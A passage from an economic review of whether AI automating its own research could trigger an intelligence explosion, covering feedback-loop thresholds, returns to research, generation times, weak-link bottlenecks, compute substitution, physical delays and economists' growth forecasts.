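| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 60-fold | 3.7 | 4% |

The 9% estimate is enough to pass the threshold if efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year, and Anson Ho guesses that it grows tenfold. The published evidence on algorithms can therefore support either answer.

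Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how large the share was to begin with. Including it would lower the estimated return to research and raise the threshold.

The assumption that algorithms can replace computing power is also doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they are too advanced for the available computing power, and $v$ falls to zero. However, developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for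 algorithms that work better in small runs.

Spending data offer another way to estimate the missing term. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input shows how strongly research effort responds to that input. Older studies imply that one more point of capability is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. Reaching the 15% threshold would then require a developer to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. Developers don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

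### Is the loop getting stronger?

The 9% estimate is an average, and the response has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 9 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added enough to meet the threshold.

Other evidence suggests the same. Anthropic compared its researchers' and models' choices of what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's informal staff polls also suggest a stronger response, since the average reported gain doubled to about 12-fold within a few months. If those answers were accurate, staff supplied all of the research effort, and the models improved by no more than 4.5 points between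 polls, the response would have reached 15% a point. METR gives very little weight to the polls, which can't establish that the loop has passed 1.

An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents run out of good ideas sooner than people do. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so a better agent or a different task could change it. It is still a reason not to assume that research output will grow in proportion to spending on AI researchers.

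AI may also improve only some kinds of algorithm. By Amdahl's law, if AI eliminated nearly all of the computation in one half of a training run, the whole run would be only about twice as efficient. Progress could accelerate while AI improved that half and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect spurts because AI will probably be better at work that takes few resources to check, such as making existing code run faster, than at designing new kinds of model.

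### Adding chips and the wider economy

The condition so far holds computing power fixed, but better AI also helps engineers design chips and earns money that developers can spend on them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these effects as a network of research sectors. Progress in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research in all of them. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined technological and economic feedback loops are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

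A network can meet this condition even if none of its parts could do so alone. Suppose 1% better software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.6% and the yearly gain in chips by 0.5%, and 1% better chips raise the yearly gain in chips by 0.6% and in software by 0.5%. Each technology's growth rate would fall if the other stood still. But if both improve by 1%, both yearly gains rise by 1.1%, which is more than the technologies themselves improved, so both growth rates increase. In general, a network meets the condition if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects exceeds 1. This eigenvalue, which is 1.1 here, measures how strongly the technologies amplify one another when they all improve together.

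World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a simpler, economic version of the condition. Growth is explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. But the simulation starts with fully automated software research, which no developer has achieved. The six-year figure is best read as a sign that small gains outside software can matter a great deal once software research is automated.

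The economic loop can also operate inside one company, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. We can estimate its strength from Cunningham and colleagues' version of the network condition. Assuming that computing power supplies two-thirds of research effort and that chip purchases rise in step with revenue, each extra point on the index would have to raise revenue by about 4% for this loop to lift the total from just under 0.6 to 1. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year while the record score has risen about 14 points a year, which works out at 8% a point.

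This suggests the loop through money could be stronger than the loop through research. But other things besides better models raise revenue, investors still pay for much of the companies' spending, and chip factories take years to build. If the combined strength of the loops were already above 1, we would expect the stock of AI chips to grow at a rising rate, and recent figures don't show that.

There is much less sign of a feedback loop through the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

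### How fast and how far software could go

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that using AI to fully automate AI development could set off a runaway feedback loop and extremely fast progress, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

Full automation simplifies the condition. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so $uv$ is 1 and progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional test is whether algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1 is on the boundary.

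Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of such an acceleration in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their answer depends on how much full automation speeds up research at first, how large the return to research is, and how far software can improve. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one, an average speed-up of more than 10 times. These odds depend heavily on judgement, since nobody has observed full automation or the limits of software.

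Chan and colleagues reach a similar view with more recent evidence in a September 2026 paper. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time.

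The first step is to estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

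They then estimate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the history of three areas of AI research, where the central estimates of the returns to research were between 1.2 and 1.9. With the averages across the three areas, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\phi = -0.01$, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its initial pace after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

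Software progress would reach the tenfold speed only at the end of those 17 months. Over the whole period, software would advance by about 40 months of normal progress, an average of 2.4 times the normal pace. The calculation also starts from today's pace, although replacing a few thousand researchers with millions would presumably speed up research at once.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is hard to accept, because it means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as many ideas. If we lower $\lambda$ to 0.75 and keep the same return to research, reaching a tenfold pace takes about two and a half years. That is still very fast, so the timing depends less on $\lambda$ than on whether the return is above 1.

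The return is uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the true return lower. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour roughly, by counting people who published papers. On the other hand, the estimates leave out most post-training improvements, and a smarter AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

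Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold, but they expect that newer systems are approaching it.

### The time each generation takes

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, but developers need time to design, train and test each new model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of each cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether capability can become infinite in the equations.

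If every generation takes three months and successive models are 2, 4 and 8 times as capable as their predecessors, growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date because only four generations fit into a year. If instead every model is just twice as capable as the last, but the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into a year and capability would become infinite. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite, however large each improvement is.

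Generation times probably can't shrink that far. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. In the earlier example with a product of 1.4, suppose each generation doubles efficiency and can't take less than three months. Acceleration would stop after four generations, with progress about 2.5 times as fast as at the start. For progress to become ten times as fast with three-month generations, each model would have to be about 15 times as efficient as the one before. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

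Ord therefore expects any intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Growth would speed up as AI shortened each generation, settle at a much faster exponential rate once generations could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some other limit. Such a period could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring ten years of progress without any explosion in the mathematical sense.

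His analysis also limits what Cunningham and colleagues' test can predict. Each term can change as AI improves, so a product above 1 today would be evidence that progress is accelerating but not that the acceleration will last, and a product below 1 wouldn't rule out an explosion later. Since the measurements are rough and the outcome changes sharply near 1, the most useful evidence may be whether the product is rising and how quickly developers can produce each generation.

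### Faster AI and faster technology

The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but other fields may need different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic progress includes only narrow capabilities.

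Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the yearly gain in efficiency by 1.2%, so algorithmic progress speeds up. Suppose the same rise also weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3%, perhaps because AI runs short of data about other kinds of work. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up.

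Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Progress would probably speed up most where computers can easily check results, as in software, games and mathematics, and could remain slow in fields with less clearly defined problems. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic fits this pattern because it concerns well-defined tasks.

The separation may not last, because a system built to do well on AI research benchmarks might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because new technologies also need experiments, specialized materials and regulatory approval.

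A product below 1 also does not rule out a century of technological progress in a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, about half of the growth in AI research effort comes from adding computing power, so their forecast could still hold if computing power keeps growing and AI can do nearly all kinds of research.

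## Allowing for the parts of research and production that stay slow

The 100-million-fold rise in the transistors on people's desks since the 1970s has not lifted US growth above its usual 2% a year. Charles Jones argues that this is because computers sped up some tasks enormously and left others much as they were. In his example, a computer can invert a huge matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

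He calls these slow tasks weak links. Michael Kremer formalized the idea in 1993 as the "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle, and very cheap computing likewise adds little to an economy that is short of something else.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive. They divide the economy's tasks into a group that AI takes over, with output $Y_\infty$, and all the others, with output $Y_0$. Total output, $Y$, is given by

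$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \alpha_0\,Y_0^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha_\infty\,Y_\infty^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where the $\alpha$ terms reflect the importance of each group and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. In competitive markets, each term on the right is the same fraction of the total as that group's share of income. If the AI group earns a share $s$, its term makes up $s$ of the total and the other term makes up $1-s$.

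When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the AI group's term falls to zero as its output becomes infinite. The other term stays the same, and solving for output gives

$$\frac{Y_{new}}{Y_{old}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

About 2% of US income goes to software. About two-thirds goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer. The table shows how much output would rise if software or this cognitive work became infinitely productive, and includes a case where AI takes over nearly everything.

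| Tasks that become infinitely productive | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Cognitive labour (a third of income) | 19% | 50% | 3.4-fold |
| Tasks earning 95% of income | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. Conversable Economist reports that in the published version of Jones's essay, replacing all cognitive labour also raises output by 19%, although such labour makes up half of all inputs in that version. The formula gives that result if $\sigma$ is 0.2.

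These are one-off gains. If the 19% arrived over twenty years, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, a speed-up factor of 1.4 for an economy that otherwise grows 2% a year. A tenfold speed-up lasting a decade would leave output about six times as high as it otherwise would be. At $\sigma = 0.3$, that would require infinite productivity in tasks that earn 98% of income. The required share is 83% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 45% at $\sigma = 0.75$.

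The formula underestimates the gain in one respect, because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. People whose work AI had taken over would presumably look for other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the gain from automating cognitive labour would then be 48% instead of 19%. Many office workers would be less productive than existing workers in jobs such as electrical work, at least at first, so the true gain is probably between these two figures.

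### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use weak links to reinterpret economic history. In their model, a machine and a person cost the same at the moment a firm automates a task, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people. If a machine's advantage grows by 3.6% a year, the task costs about half as much after twenty years as it would if people still did it.

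This leads to a simple equation for TFP growth:

$$g_{TFP} = g_{base} + s_K\,(g_{machines} - g_{people})$$

Here $s_K$ is capital's share of income, and $g_{machines}$ and $g_{people}$ are the rates at which machines and people get better at their tasks. The baseline, $g_{base}$, consists of people's improvement and everything else that raises productivity across all tasks.

To separate these terms, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool compile a record of past automation. For each industry, it listed at least 100 tasks that people could in principle do and that were essential both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at regular intervals. In private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

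As people concentrate on fewer tasks, they get more done in each. With $\sigma = 0.3$, this effect accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percentage points, of yearly growth in labour's productivity. The measured growth was 2.3 points, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year. Nearly all TFP growth then comes from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

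The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half as high, the baseline rises to 1.1% a year, almost all of TFP growth, and the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to measure the uncertainty. Their estimate of automation's share of past growth has also changed, from around half in a February talk, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), to 87% in the March draft.

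### Two simulations

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop described earlier, in which new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. For the idea production function, they use the usual economy-wide values of $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$.

In the version that continues past patterns, machines keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had in private business. Growth rises to 2.5% a year by 2075, a speed-up factor of 1.25. In 2060, income is only 13% higher than with constant growth. These figures come from the March 2026 draft, and Charles Jones's slides of 1 May give slightly higher ones.

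In the other version, which the slides call "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth in 2040 is 9.6% a year in the March draft and 13% in the May slides, which is 6.5 times the present rate. Bayesian Investor reports that a later draft uses an elasticity of 0.2. A lower elasticity would by itself slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too.

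This faster version is more a thought experiment than a forecast. Its simulated growth starts above 4%, about twice the actual rate. It also bases the machines' advantage on an industry whose products improved unusually quickly, and nobody knows whether nursing or construction could improve as quickly.

Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks will always need people. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually drops to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks, but if machines can take over everything, growth explodes. In the version based on past patterns, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so slow growth over the coming decades would not rule out an explosion later.

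In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Long-run growth is then $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$, where $n$ is population growth and $\Phi$ measures the strength of the loop from ideas to output and back to ideas. Jones and Tonetti estimate $\Phi$ at 0.95 for past patterns, so 1% population growth would give long-run growth of 19% a year. If $\Phi$ were 0.90, it would be 9%. Their approximate formula for $\Phi$ implies that halving ChatGPT's automation rate would lower $\Phi$ to about 0.6 and long-run growth to between 1% and 2%. We therefore can't infer much about the distant future from the historical data, although the slow start is more robust.

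### Whether the weak links will last

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, the slow tasks that economists treat as serious constraints. The usual reply is that AI and robots will soon do those tasks too. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on.

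If that happened, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter, because no task would require a person. Bayesian Investor expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain. These would still limit the economy's productivity, but a shortage of energy might be easier to fix than a shortage of people.

The 2030 date depends on robots. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can now learn much as people do, and that the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Part of the evidence is METR's time horizons for computer work, which Bayesian Investor extends to physical work. This is hard to justify, because METR's tasks involve no lifting, wiring or patient care, and progress on physical tasks has often been slower than it looked. Jones notes that getting from the 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles to today's self-driving cars took more than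 twenty years.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones argues that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, while automating all of them lowers wages.

Another objection is that the data stop too early. The industry records that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, before companies had AI agents that could complete long tasks. Bayesian Investor thinks general-purpose AI has already broken the old trend in automation, but that its effect was too small to show up by then. These records can't show whether that is right, and the missing years matter a great deal for a forecast of the 2030s.

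The estimate of $\sigma$ also comes from past data. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of earlier studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer papers that found 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the studies include the effect of firms automating more tasks as machines get cheaper, which $\sigma$ excludes. Computers provide separate evidence that $\sigma$ is below 1. Their share of income has fallen since about 2000 as computing became cheaper, whereas it should have risen if the elasticity were above 1.

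All of this evidence comes from modest changes in prices and quantities, while the formula takes one input to infinity. If AI services became almost free, people might redesign products and companies to use much more of them, as they did with electricity. That would make the long-run elasticity higher than the historical one. Infinitely productive cognitive labour raises output by 19% if $\sigma = 0.3$ but more than triples it if $\sigma = 0.75$, so a moderate error in the elasticity could change the forecast greatly.

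Weak links slow the benefits of AI more than the harms, because a new drug must pass every stage of development, while a criminal can do damage by breaking a single link in a system. Jones therefore warns that misuse of AI, such as an attack on the financial system, could come well before large economic gains.

### Bottlenecks in research

The same reasoning applies to faster research, since a discovery also takes many steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones), models a laboratory with a fixed budget. In the model, AI's effect on the laboratory's rate of progress depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the other tasks limit overall progress.

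If some tasks become infinitely productive and $r$ is the share of the budget that used to pay for all the others, progress at first speeds up by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

This gain is larger than the one in Jones and Tonetti's formula by a factor of $1/r$, because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. With $\sigma = 0.5$, which Benjamin Jones uses for most of his examples, the gain is a factor of $1/r^2$.

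About two-thirds of research spending goes to labour, and the other third pays for computers, instruments, buildings and materials. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do this for only half of that third, because telescopes and centrifuges stayed the same, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The next table assumes $\sigma = 0.5$. Its last column shows the result of entering each gain, as a jump in research effort, into MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, which allows for duplication and for ideas getting harder to find. The last two rows show the same formula applied to a laboratory where half of the non-labour tasks never improve.

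| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Initial gain | Years of normal progress in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| Half of non-labour tasks | 1.4-fold | 13 |
| All non-labour tasks | 2.25-fold | 17 |
| All non-labour tasks and 25% of human tasks | 4-fold | 23 |
| All non-labour tasks and 50% of human tasks | 9-fold | 35 |
| All non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 225-fold | 102 |
| Half of non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 18-fold | 47 |
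| Half of non-labour tasks and all human tasks | 36-fold | 61 |

In the table, a century of progress in a decade is possible if AI takes over 90% of human research tasks. The earlier estimate required about 99.5%, because it assumed that no amount of AI work could make up for slow human work. But if the instruments and materials that now take a sixth of research spending never improved, the decade would bring only about 60 years of progress, even after AI had replaced every researcher.

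These are upper limits because they assume infinite productivity. Benjamin Jones also calculates the effects of finite improvements. To make progress ten times as fast at first, AI would have to take over at least a little more than half of human research tasks, however good it was at them. If it took over 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive; at 80%, only about ten times. Beyond a certain point, widening the range of tasks AI can do therefore helps more than making it better at the ones it already does.

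Some evidence supports the value of 0.5. Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and compared each team's results with its members' records. In every field, weaker members pulled down the results by more than a simple average would imply, and the typical field fitted an elasticity of about 0.5. But this evidence comes from differences among people, and the relation between people and AI could be different.

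Experience with older research tools also suggests strong bottlenecks. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk from April 2026, Benjamin Jones notes that statistical software takes seconds to do a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Economists use it constantly, but he doubts that they now learn about the economy ten times as fast. He adds that an AI system's errors matter more in research than in an exam, where 98% is an excellent mark, because a rocket with 2% of its parts missing won't fly.

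Unlike statistical software, AI might eventually choose the questions as well as do the calculations. Past experience is therefore a better guide to AI that stays limited to certain tasks than to AI that can do all of them. The speedup will also vary by field. Nearly all the work in mathematics and software design is cognitive, so Benjamin Jones thinks very capable AI could multiply progress there enormously but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly.

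### Computing power as a bottleneck

Software research is also limited by the computing power available for experiments. Whether many AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how computing power per researcher changed as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

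In the basic model, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is about 2.6. As computing got cheaper, developers used much more of it per researcher, so the two appear to be good substitutes. With an elasticity above 1, enough AI researchers could keep progress accelerating without more chips.

Their other model assumes that experiments are useful only if they are close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments have become more expensive even though computing power has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the elasticity is close to zero, so extra researchers would be nearly useless without more computing power. Whitfill and Wu had about ten years of data from four companies, which was not enough to tell which model is right.

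METR's assessment of Anthropic provides a rough check on estimates of the elasticity $\sigma$. Staff account for about a third of the cost of AI research, by the estimate used earlier. With a fixed supply of computing power, Jones and Tonetti's formula limits the gain from infinitely productive researchers to 19% at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 50% at $\sigma = 0.5$. Yet METR's figures imply that AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. If both the cost share and METR's figures are right, $\sigma$ must be above about 0.57, which would rule out the most pessimistic estimates.

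This check is weak evidence, because METR is very unsure how much of the acceleration AI caused. AI might also have helped researchers get more from each experiment, which would ease the shortage of computing power rather than substitute for computing power. An elasticity of 0.6 would still limit the gain to 1.8-fold, so Anthropic would already be close to the limit and would need more chips to go much faster.

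### Experiments, trials and factories

Some delays remain even if a laboratory has plenty of money and researchers. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) contrasts software, which AI can test thousands of times without physical processes, with drugs and chips, which need them for testing.

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators authorized it only in December. Faster design could have saved a few days out of those eleven months. Most of the remaining time went into manufacturing and human trials, and the largest trial had about 30,000 participants.

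A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease. The expected number of cases is the number of participants times the infection rate times the length of the trial, so doubling the number of participants can halve the wait. More money and better planning can therefore shorten this kind of trial, but they can't shorten one that measures five-year survival unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts it. AI could help find such signs, but researchers would have to check them against long-term results.

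The pandemic is also evidence that many delays are matters of choice. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. For Covid-19, governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Similar urgency could speed up other research, although few projects would receive as much money and attention.

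Construction also takes time. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there around the end of 2024. At ten times the pace of Moore's law, transistor counts would double 17 times in the three and a half years that took. That pace would require improving chips without building a new factory for each generation. Some projects are faster. In 2024 xAI fitted out the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, partly by using an existing building.

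A fixed delay doesn't strictly limit progress, because each round of testing could bring a larger improvement, but the improvements would have to be very large. A typical technology improves about 15% a year, so over a three-year cycle of design, building and testing it gets 1.6 times as good. To progress ten times as fast with the same cycle, it would have to become 90 times as good in each round. Better simulation might allow somewhat larger steps, but most physical technologies seem unlikely to improve that much between tests.

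### What economists forecast

Economists who study growth are far from a consensus on AI, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl. Jones and Tonetti cite two 2024 forecasts for the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7 points. If TFP would otherwise grow 1.25% a year, it would grow less than 1.1 times as fast with AI under the first forecast and about 1.6 times as fast under the second.

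Both forecasts multiply the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. Acemoglu estimates that firms will profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and that it will cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%. This gives a one-off gain of roughly 0.7%, spread over the decade. Aghion and Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and get between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year.

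Neither calculation includes AI speeding up research, which is the main reason to expect a large acceleration. Both also predate the wide use of AI agents, so Acemoglu's 4.6% now looks low. His forecast is best read as an estimate of what 2024-level AI would add by making existing work cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations include research, and growth still rises slowly when the simulations follow past patterns. But measured economic growth can leave out what people value most about new technology. Conversable Economist cites Charles Jones's point that AI might help researchers make faster progress against cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. If people lived several more healthy decades as a result, GDP would include only a small part of the benefit.
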